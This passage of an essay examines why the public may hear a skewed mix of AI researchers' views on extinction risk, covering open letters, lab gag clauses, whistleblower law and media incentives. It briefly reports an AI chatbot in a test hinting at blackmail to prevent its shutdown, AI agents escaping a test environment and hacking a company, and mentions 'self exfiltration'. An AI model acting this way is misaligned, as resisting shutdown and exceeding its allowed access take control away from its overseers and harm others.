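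A letter can get past this obstacle if the organisers collect signatures before they publish any. Nobody has to go first in public, and people who hesitate can learn roughly how many others have agreed. *Pacing the Frontier* seems to have worked this way, since The Next Web notes that Bloomberg had reported it was circulating, and it appeared with more than a thousand names already on it. Mild wording lowers the threshold for signing further, because a signature on a cautious text is easier to defend. But each extra name adds less to the letter's effect, so signing is worthwhile only if the personal risk falls faster than the benefit as the list grows.

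The model assumes that people already hold the opinion and wait until it is safe to express it. But people may also adopt an opinion because others have expressed it. Lichtenberg calls this an information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own judgement and copy the group once enough others have visibly taken a side. If that happened here, a thousand signatures would represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. The letter's website doesn't show which signatories reached their opinion independently, though comments from people like Gao and Ball suggest that at least some had thought it through.

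John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is something everybody knows and knows that the others know. An employee who had assumed they were alone could now see hundreds of colleagues on a public list, which may have made them more willing to speak the next time. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all spoke in their own names six weeks later, in much starker terms. The timing is consistent with the letter having encouraged them, but so much else happened in those weeks that it may have had little effect.

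In this model, the first person to speak isn't necessarily the most frightened. The first may be a 75-year-old who has finished his technical work, or someone paid by an institute that wants the public alarmed. An employee who is just as frightened but has a mortgage and a promising safety project at the company might wait until several hundred colleagues have spoken.

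## Whom do employers' rules keep quiet?

An employee who waits for colleagues to speak first may fear breaking a written rule, or may only fear annoying the boss. Employers restrain their staff in several ways, and each keeps different statements out of the public debate.

A confidentiality agreement protects information, such as the results of tests on an unreleased model. A researcher who has signed one can still say that she puts the chance of extinction at 30%, but she may have to leave out the test results that led her to that estimate. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Under such a clause, she could probably say that AI may kill everyone, but not that her employer is reckless to build it.

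| Restraint | What it restricts | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | sharing the company's private information | nearly all staff | usually continues after they leave |
| Non-disparagement clause | criticism of the company | anyone who signed one, on joining or on leaving | varies, sometimes for life |
| Media approval | interviews and podcasts without permission | current staff | until they leave |
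| Publication review | papers the company hasn't cleared | current staff who publish | until they leave, though confidential results stay secret |
| Informal costs to a career | nothing on paper | anyone who wants to keep working in the field | as long as they want to |

Informal pressure to stay quiet is the hardest kind to observe. In October 2026, current and former Google DeepMind staff told the BBC they feared that speaking publicly about the company's military work could hurt their careers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of talking in public, which was stronger at OpenAI. Looking back, he often couldn't name anything he should have been afraid of. He was scared of getting fired even at a time when he hardly cared whether he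 stayed.

Leaving has its own drawbacks. Some DeepMind employees in Britain can't join a rival for up to a year after they go, according to a Business Insider report relayed in heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google keeps paying their salaries, and this restriction doesn't prevent them from giving interviews. But a year is a long time to be away from frontier research, so an employee who wants to move to a lab she trusts more may put off resigning.

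### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented attempt to keep former staff quiet came to light in May 2024, when Vox published the terms OpenAI offered to departing employees. They had to promise never to criticise the company and never to tell anyone about the promise. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, this stake was worth more than everything else they owned.

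OpenAI also had leverage over former staff through its control of equity sales. The company was private, so they could turn their equity into cash only at the occasional sales it arranged, and its documents allowed it to exclude them. Someone could therefore keep equity worth a fortune and never be able to sell it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, though he said the equity at stake made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Few people can afford to risk that much, and the ban on mentioning the agreement hid how many others had signed. An outsider who noticed that former employees seldom criticized OpenAI couldn't tell whether they were satisfied with the company or had signed the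 agreement.

Sam Altman apologised after the Vox report. He said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the threat. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return. The reversal should have let Kokotajlo keep the equity he had accepted losing.

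In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The dangers they listed included misinformation and inequality as well as extinction (Robson 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They argued that the public depends on insiders because AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems and can't be relied on to share it voluntarily (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*).

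The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop forbidding criticism about risks, and to stop punishing it by withholding equity
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

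Some of the signatories appeared to be afraid of being named. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The only current employee of either company who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released its former staff from their promises two weeks earlier, but some of them evidently still thought it unwise to be seen criticising the industry.

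### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Two years later, Google faced a similar dispute in Britain. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* traces it to 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries and that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He complained that it made no exception for disclosures that whistleblowing law protects.

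Other British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Kirsch wrote that colleagues were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports that Google responded to the wider protest by pointing to its internal channels for raising concerns and its rules against retaliation. These might help an employee who wants the company to fix something, but an employee who wants to warn the public about a danger needs permission to speak outside the company.

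On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that in new contracts the clause no longer applied after employment ended. Existing contracts didn't change, and new staff still couldn't criticise Google while they worked there. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that employees wanted Google to delete the clause from the old contracts too. They had some reason to insist, since a company can go back on an announcement more easily than on a signed amendment.

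Liguori and Kirsch's objections were mainly about military contracts rather than extinction, so on this evidence neither is a pessimist. The clause would equally cover an employee who thought Google exaggerated the dangers of AI to impress investors. It also left staff some room to take a position in public, since an employee could oppose a use of AI without attacking the company, at least until the company signed a contract for that use. In March 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's French report *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*.

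### What whistleblower law covers

British law overrides part of the Google clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. To qualify, a disclosure must contain information, and the worker must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or another failure listed in the Act.

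The Act is poorly suited to protecting a researcher who voices a general fear of superintelligence. It covers dangers that are "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna*, a case about legal duties, an appeal tribunal took that word to mean more probable than not. If a court read it the same way for dangers, a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% would fail the test, even though that is a terrifying risk. The Act can protect workers who go to the press, but on much stricter terms than those who go to their employer or a regulator.

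California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, passed a law specifically for AI companies, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from stopping or punishing reports by employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety requirements, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response.

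SB 53's new protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so they probably wouldn't have covered him. The protections also apply only to reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or suitable people inside the company. An alignment researcher who learns that her company hid a dangerous test result can take it to the attorney general, but the law doesn't protect her if she says on a podcast that the whole industry is gambling with human lives.

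Older Californian laws fill some of the gaps. One protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. Another forbids employers to control their staff's political activities, and might protect a researcher who campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. But if she had given an interview without permission, her employer would probably say it had disciplined her for that and not for her politics.

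Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect a wider range of workers than SB 53, including contractors, and stop companies from making them sign those rights away. It covers reports of legal violations, security flaws and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. To be protected, workers would have to report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people within the company. So the bill, too, would do little for an employee who simply wants to tell the public how worried she is.

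### How a researcher gets on a podcast

Most researchers will never have anything to report to an attorney general, but many have opinions that would interest a journalist. Nanda said in 2025 that he thinks the press office at a large company lets employees give interviews if it trusts them not to say something that leads to a hostile headline about what a safety researcher there believes. An employee may hold alarming opinions as long as she expresses them carefully, and technical language helps. "Self exfiltration" means much the same thing as an AI escaping from the data centre, but it is harder for a journalist to turn into a headline.

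Nanda saw this as a repeated game, in which a researcher who embarrasses the company once won't get permission the next time. It is hard to embarrass the company even once on a podcast, because company press offices often demand the right to edit the recording. Hosts have a reason to cooperate, since they may want to interview others from the same lab. Nanda thought giving interviews without permission was a much more serious offence than posting something provocative online, even if the post went viral. Companies might well not notice a remark on an obscure blog.

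He doubted that a company would fire anyone for the opinion itself. He could imagine one firing an employee who kept going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things that made the company look bad. A single lapse might bring only a warning. He was more concerned that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers.

Alex Turner's protest over the Pentagon deal fits this account of online posts. While he still worked at Google DeepMind, he wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement (Fortune, 2026). He resigned voluntarily in June. His case shows that an employee could criticise a major contract in public and keep his job for at least a few weeks, though it doesn't prove that Google would tolerate other posts.

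Nanda thought audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't saying everything they think. He regretted that some people who watched his interviews might draw the wrong conclusions, but he thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Nate Soares found the arrangement much more troubling. He argued that if alignment researchers may discuss their hopeful technical ideas but not their horror at the race, listeners will think the researchers have things under control. He would rather such a researcher resign and give the restriction as the reason.

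He also saw a less drastic option, which was for a researcher warned about discussing extinction to ask senior management whether the company really meant to forbid its safety staff from saying what its own leaders say. The press office might object to such remarks out of habit, as it would to remarks about data centres' electricity use. Nanda agreed that large companies are incoherent in this way, and therefore thought that a press office's caution is weak evidence of how the same company will treat a technical safety proposal.

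### When extinction was off limits

Vishal Maini, a former communications officer at DeepMind, has said that the lab once barred public talk of extinction risk. Researchers couldn't satisfy a rule like that by wording their statements carefully, as they could with the one Nanda describes. Taken literally, it would also have stopped a researcher from saying that extinction was very unlikely. But she would have lost less than a more worried colleague, since she could still talk about medicine or mathematics without hiding anything she cared about.

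Maini's account is that of one former employee, but an incident from 2022 is consistent with it. Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind who also held a university post in Australia, co-wrote a paper on how a superintelligent AI could come into fatal conflict with humanity. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that the company asked for its name to be removed from an article about the paper. DeepMind called Hutter's listed affiliation an error, said he had contributed only in his university role, and declined to say whether it agreed with his conclusions. The incident also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that many companies would dislike a headline crediting them with predicting the end of humanity, even without a rule on the subject.

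Google has also objected to papers on more ordinary dangers. In 2020 it told the AI researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper about the ethical problems of large language models or take her name off it. Vice reports that Google then fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Margaret Mitchell, who lost her job at Google in the same dispute, wrote that the company had "FULL say over what we published". Neither woman was warning about extinction, so publication review can silence people who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

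Some restrictions are commercial. DeepMind introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers to protect its lead over rivals, according to the news summary *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*. This removes evidence rather than opinions from the debate, and the missing papers could make AI look either safer or more dangerous.

The official message in those years was cheerful. Dex Hunter-Torricke helped DeepMind shape its public messaging after the release of ChatGPT. He left in late 2025 to campaign for restraints on the industry and told TIME, "I only told half the story". He now has a cause to promote, but his account is plausible because few companies pay a communications executive to publicize the downsides of their work.

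Any ban on the subject at DeepMind has since lapsed. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. In August 2026 she told Fortune (2026) that the chance was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Her answer is consistent with an estimate of 0.1% or 40%, so a press office would have little reason to object to it. Nanda's figure of at least 10%, given on film while he worked there, is better evidence that the company's researchers can now be specific.

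### Which opinions go missing

How a rule affects the mix of views the public hears depends on whom it silences. Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers, 40 of them pessimists, and that without restrictions a fifth of each group would speak in public. The public would hear from 8 pessimists and 12 others, so pessimists would make up 40% of the lab's speakers, the same as their share of its researchers. Suppose also that 10 pessimists and 10 other researchers speak from outside the lab.

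If the lab bans alarming statements, the 8 pessimists go quiet and the 12 others keep talking, so the public hears only calm views from the lab. If the lab bans all public statements, all 20 go quiet, and its staff no longer give a false impression. But the public then hears only from outsiders, half of whom are pessimists in this example.

Now suppose the general ban stays in place, and 5 pessimists and 3 others resign. Four of the pessimists and one of the others speak publicly. The pessimists do so because they left partly to warn people. Pessimists then make up 80% of the people from the lab who speak publicly, twice their share of its staff.

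| Rule at the lab | Pessimists who speak from the lab | Others who speak from the lab | Pessimists' share of the lab's voices | Pessimists' share of all voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 8 | 12 | 40% | 45% |
| Ban on alarming statements | 0 | 12 | 0% | 31% |
| Ban on all statements | 0 | 0 | no voices | 50% |
| Ban on all statements, after 8 resignations | 4 | 1 | 80% | 56% |

A lifetime non-disparagement clause could also silence the five former employees, which would bring the overall share back to 50%. If the lab lets its 8 pessimists speak as long as they sound calm, the audience hears 10 alarmed people among 40, or 25%, compared with 31% when those 8 say nothing.

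Employers' actual rules resemble different rows of the table. Media approval, as Nanda describes it, acts much like a ban on alarming statements, because a researcher who calls AI manageable seldom embarrasses her employer. Non-disparagement clauses are closer to a ban on all criticism, though they most restrict people who think their company is doing something terrible. Resignation has the opposite effect, and may explain why the public can hear too little alarm from current employees and too much from former ones.

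Not everyone who leaves speaks straight away. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind in July 2026 but didn't issue his warning until mid-September (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans*). The need to keep his job there can't explain the delay. Some people also get around the rules without resigning by talking to reporters anonymously, as two current DeepMind employees did when they described the lifetime clause to The Washington Post. The public then hears the opinion but can't judge how senior or well informed the speaker is.

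### Labs that let their staff talk

Anthropic's rules seem looser than most. In July 2024, after the scandal at OpenAI, it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. A few months later it wrote into its safety policy that no such clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that they had signed one.

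Anthropic's employees have behaved as if they believe this. In the 2025 discussion, Soares cited Evan Hubinger as proof that a researcher could speak bluntly and keep working at Anthropic. The Anthropic employee who called the world's approach reckless said they had faced little social penalty for expressing such opinions inside the company, but didn't expect the same at other labs. Hubinger and Samuel Marks also backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic, but they did so online, which according to Nanda is the easiest place to be blunt. Their posts don't show that Anthropic would have approved the same words for a television interview.

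Strict rules also haven't protected companies from criticism. Before Coxon resigned, most public rebukes from departing researchers had been directed at OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely avoided them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's conduct may have given researchers more to complain about, or its attempt to silence them may have become one of their complaints.

If labs differ this much, the public hears disproportionately from insiders at the labs that let them talk. Suppose two labs each employ 100 safety researchers, and half are pessimists at the first lab but only a tenth at the second. If 20% of researchers speak publicly at the first lab and 2% at the second, regardless of their views, the public hears from 10 pessimists and 10 others at the first and from 2 people at the second, probably neither of them a pessimist. Pessimists then make up 10 of the 22 speakers, or 45%, though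 they are only 30% of the two labs' researchers. Neither lab has silenced pessimists in particular, and the second could bring their share of speakers closer to 30% by letting its less pessimistic staff talk.

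## Do the media favour stark claims?

A researcher whose employer lets her talk still depends on other people to pass on what she says. Editors and producers choose whom to quote, audiences choose what to click on, and social media companies choose, mostly through software, which posts to show to more people. The earlier example of 1,000 researchers used an invented figure, that the media picked up willing pessimists twice as often as their willing colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured the real ratio.

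A claim can be stark without being alarming. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI extinction is a fairy tale" are both stark, while "the chance of extinction is perhaps 5%, depending on what governments do" isn't. Media that favour alarming claims would give pessimists too much coverage, while media that favour stark claims of any kind would give both extremes too much and the people in between too little.

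### Whom editors quote

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years collecting experts' forecasts about politics and economics and checking them against events. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* reports a total of 82,361 predictions by 284 pundits. A doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information made no difference to their accuracy. The best predictor of accuracy was fame, and the more the media celebrated pundits, the worse their forecasts were.

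In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock attributes the attention experts get to how they think. "Hedgehogs" explain the world with one grand theory and sound sure of themselves, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and keep adding "however". Foxes made fewer mistakes, but hedgehogs got more attention. Overconfidence was common among both pessimists and optimists. "Doomsters" gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time, and "boomsters" gave 65% to rosy ones that came true 15% of the time.

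By this account, a television producer would rather book Yudkowsky (over 95%) or LeCun (effectively zero) than a researcher who says 10% and explains the uncertainties at length. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says broadcasters can pit opposing hedgehogs against each other, which he finds entertaining but not very helpful for accuracy.

His results don't show that famous AI pessimists are wrong. He studied forecasts whose outcomes are known, and we don't yet know whether Yudkowsky's will come true. A doomster who puts the chance of a bleak outcome at 70% is also making a bolder claim than Hinton, whose 10–20% implies that humanity will probably survive.

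Climate coverage helps to show whether the media favour alarm or disagreement, because the best-known dissenters play down the danger. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared coverage of 386 prominent contrarians, who reject the scientific consensus on global warming, with coverage of 386 highly cited climate researchers. In a collection of about 100,000 articles, the contrarians appeared in 26,072, 49% more than the scientists' 17,530. But in 30 mainstream outlets the groups were almost level, at 2,482 articles for the contrarians and 2,463 for the scientists. Among people with academic publications, the scientists led by 38% in those outlets.

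The overall gap means little by itself. The contrarians' names came from speaker lists for contrarian conferences, a contrarian report's lead authors and a website that tracks climate disinformation, which means many were included because they had spoken out. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) concede in *Addendum* that simply showing that the contrarians were more visible would be "tautological" given how they chose the groups. They also counted every mention of a name, so an article that debunked a contrarian raised that contrarian's total.

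Mainstream outlets gave dissenters about as much coverage as other scientists, even though surveys put dissenters at only a few per cent of scientists. Petersen and colleagues suggest that journalists may have been seeking balance. If so, editors gave space to disagreement even when it was reassuring, and the same habit in AI coverage could help LeCun as much as Yudkowsky.

### What people click on and share

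The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many clicked. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from between January 2013 and April 2015. Because each experiment kept the story the same, any consistent difference in clicks came from how Upworthy presented it.

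In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so if 10,000 people saw a headline, one more negative word would raise the number of clicks from about 139 to 142. That is a tiny effect for any one story, but a site that always picks the winning headline could end up gloomier than its writers intended. A mistake in the analysis is unlikely, because two teams studied the same data separately and got almost identical results before they joined forces, according to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*.

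The researchers also expected frightening words to attract clicks, but words linked to fear slightly lowered the click rate. Words linked to sadness raised it slightly, and words linked to anger had no clear effect. These results count against the idea that fear always attracts readers, though Upworthy advertised itself as a positive site, so its readers may have been more easily put off by fear than most.

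Fear seems to do better when people decide what to share. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing, and they suggest that sharing differs from clicking because clicking is private, whereas people share partly with their reputation or group in mind. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports its main finding in its title and points out that this pattern would encourage journalists to produce more negative articles. Social media companies' software then ranks what users have shared, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it adds a bias of its own or only magnifies what users already do.

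Changing one word in a title may matter a good deal on video platforms. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, gave an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the creators' event in Berkeley. His video on a test by Anthropic, in which a chatbot hinted that it might use blackmail to prevent its own shutdown, flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Both words are negative, so a method that only counts negative words would have missed the change. One video proves little, because YouTube may have begun to recommend it for some other reason.

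Stark claims still need an audience to be widely seen. ControlAI, one of the nonprofits that pay creators, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

### How much AI coverage concerns extinction?

At least until late 2024, news stories about AI's dangers did not focus heavily on extinction, which suggests that news organisations weren't choosing stories just for how alarming they were. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks from AI. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024.

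| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count under several headings. The 7.2% that dealt with existential risk amounts to about 1,180 articles, or only about 3% of the 42,853 the team first found through AI keywords. Many articles in that larger collection reported no harm.

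These figures are rough. The language model's choice of exact category often differed from that of human coders, and paywalls and dead links kept the team from collecting most of the articles it wanted.

In a study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) placed 20% of American articles on AI's harms under safety, failures and limitations, behind economic and environmental harms (37.3%) and malicious use (31.1%). That category includes ordinary malfunctions, so the 20% doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable AI, such as chatbots with easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control.

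North American news about AI is gloomier than AI news elsewhere, but so is North American news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 major outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East up to September 2024. It estimated that a North American article had a 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI, and a 40.8% chance if it appeared in the same search but was mainly about something else. North American outlets also drew cautionary lessons about AI more often than the others, by 15.1 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers adjusted for each article's general tone. The study counted worries about ethics and regulation as caution, so even the remaining gap may have little to do with extinction.

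### The voices in that coverage

Safety researchers of any opinion have to compete with company executives for media coverage. Carma, a media-monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 for *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* and found that chief executives made up 43% of the main commentators. Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk had 27%, and Amodei, who talks about risk more than most of his rivals, had 4%. Carma rated 57% of all the coverage as positive. The study also advertises the monitoring that Carma sells, but independent researchers have found something similar.

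Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people it quoted worked in commercial technology. Experts from universities and nonprofits appeared less often, typically as sceptics or contrarians regardless of what they claimed. Industry also dominated coverage before ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate* covered eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of sources came from industry, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

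Chief executives aren't always reassuring, so an article that quotes only them could still be frightening. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Altman was warning about AI in September 2026.

Critics of AI pessimism remember the coverage differently. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media of 2023 as flooded with doomsday scenarios, and cites a *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, granted that there was plenty of sensationalist coverage of existential risk, but thought research showed that industry led the coverage overall. Both accounts could be accurate, because a content analysis counts a magazine cover and a short item on a software update as one article each, while readers may remember the cover for years.

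Even dramatic coverage may not change what people worry about most. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation, participants were more concerned about immediate problems such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and they remained highly concerned about those immediate problems after reading dramatic warnings.

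These counts don't show who gets quoted in the few articles that do concern extinction, which is what matters most to the dispute over safety researchers. Existential risk could appear in only 7% of articles about AI's harms while pessimists make up nine in ten of the safety researchers quoted in that 7%. The public would then hear little about extinction but still get a skewed idea of what safety researchers think. The counts are also old, as the latest ends in December 2025, nine months before Coxon's resignation.

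### Three resignation posts

Three researchers who left frontier labs announced it on social media with a warning, and the sizes of their audiences differed enormously. Lichtenberg gives the figures:

| Researcher | Company | Date | Best-known claim | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | about 1 million in 48 hours |
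| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | over 100 million within days |

Sharma's figure covers two days, and Leike's has no stated time limit. But over about two days, Coxon still had at least a hundred times as many views as Sharma. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported more than 70 million views the day after he posted, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million a day later.

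Coxon's post was starker than Lichtenberg allows when he calls Leike's nearly identical and doubts that the argument made the difference. In the sentence he quotes, Leike complains about a company's priorities, whereas Coxon wrote about everyone's death and gave a date. Yet Sharma's line about the world is also starker than Leike's about products, and it seems to have drawn a much smaller audience. One of Leike's advantages was that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the same month, after a very public fight over who should run the company.

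Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is timing. Hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres when Leike resigned, but by September 2026, 64% of Americans in one poll thought it wasn't good to build them rapidly, and at least 71% in others opposed one in their area. People who already resented the AI industry may have been readier to believe the worst of it. This could help explain Coxon's lead over Leike. It explains Coxon's lead over Sharma less well, because Sharma posted in the month when opposition was becoming a majority view. A rise in opposition from about half the public to seven in ten seems too small to explain a hundredfold rise in views.

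Incidents in the summer of 2026 fit the timing better. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Forlini thinks this gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue, which neither Leike nor Sharma could point to.

Coxon also stood out because colleagues confirmed the claims. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, told PBS News Hour that others at Anthropic could have distanced themselves from the claims, but one of its top scientists backed them instead. Evan Hubinger's reply made the warning much harder to dismiss as one junior employee's opinion. It came within hours, but people were already reading the thread by then, so the thread's spread may have partly prompted the reply as well as resulted from it. Hourly view counts from before and after the reply would give some idea of how much it added to the spread.

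Ramkumar's first explanation was that Coxon was quitting the industry. But Leike and Sharma had also resigned from their companies, so resignation alone can't explain much of the difference. Press coverage might explain more. Ramkumar mentioned that he had interviewed Coxon exclusively on the day of the resignation, and that his newspaper ran a story. Coxon gave other interviews the same day. Editors at a major newspaper had therefore chosen to cover him before it was clear that the public would be interested.

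The three posts differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed. If four separate advantages each multiplied the audience by 3.2, together they would multiply it by about 100, so starkness could be one of the four and still account for only a modest part of the gap. Bilal Chughtai's warning a week later might be a better comparison, because it was about as stark and came after the same incidents, although by then the claim was no longer news.

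### The availability cascade

A claim's modest advantage can grow as people repeat it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind, so those who have heard a warning several times find it more plausible and become more likely to repeat it, which makes it more familiar to others. An information cascade, in which people copy one another's judgments, can happen at the same time.

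A small increase in how often people share a post can greatly enlarge its audience. Say a post first reaches 100,000 people, and every 1,000 viewers bring in 900 more by sharing it. Those 900 bring in 810, and so on, until the total audience is 100,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 1 million. If every 1,000 viewers bring in 990 more, the total is 10 million. If they bring in 999, it is 100 million. An 11% rise in sharing, from 900 to 999, therefore makes the audience a hundred times larger. These figures are only illustrative, because real sharing slows down as a post ages, but they show why Coxon's words needn't have been a hundred times as gripping as Sharma's.

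The formula has no term for whether the post is true. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning just as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence about the danger. Truth would affect the spread if people checked claims before sharing them. Checking was difficult here. Forlini cites the journalist Ian Krietzberg's complaint that Coxon hadn't revealed any non-public information about the practices that worried him.

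Some reactions to a post count as evidence. Hubinger works on alignment at Anthropic and could judge Coxon's account of its staff from his own experience. Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", presumably had to rely on what people like Hubinger told him. Someone who hears the warning from both of them may therefore have only one independent source for it.

### Stark dismissals

Dismissals can spread in the same way as warnings. Philip Ball's response to the panic ran under the headline "We're all going to die, but not from AI", and the BBC quoted employees who laughed at the warnings. An employee who had written "I'm at about 4%, but it depends what you mean" would have been less quotable. Company insiders may be an exception, since a calm employee is not very newsworthy.

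Even if the media favoured stark claims on both sides equally, pessimists would make up a larger share of the researchers the public hears from than of the field. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the risk at 50%, 600 put it at 10% and 200 put it at zero. The media carry the views of 10% of each extreme group but only 2% of the middle one. The public then hears from 20 pessimists, 12 moderates and 20 dismissers. Pessimists and dismissers each make up 20% of the field but 38% of the speakers, while moderates make up 60% of the field but only 23% of the speakers.

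The speaking ratio in this example is 2.5, because 10% of the pessimists speak and only 32 of the other 800 researchers do. A ratio well above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the media prefer pessimists to sceptics. The median estimate is 10% both among the speakers and in the whole field. The mean rises from 16% in the field to about 21.5% among the speakers, because the pessimists are 40 points above the median and the dismissers can be at most 10 points below it. A viewer who watched all 52 speakers would probably conclude that the field is deeply divided over the risk of extinction, though three in five researchers in the field would give the same estimate.

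## Can the public picture be corrected?

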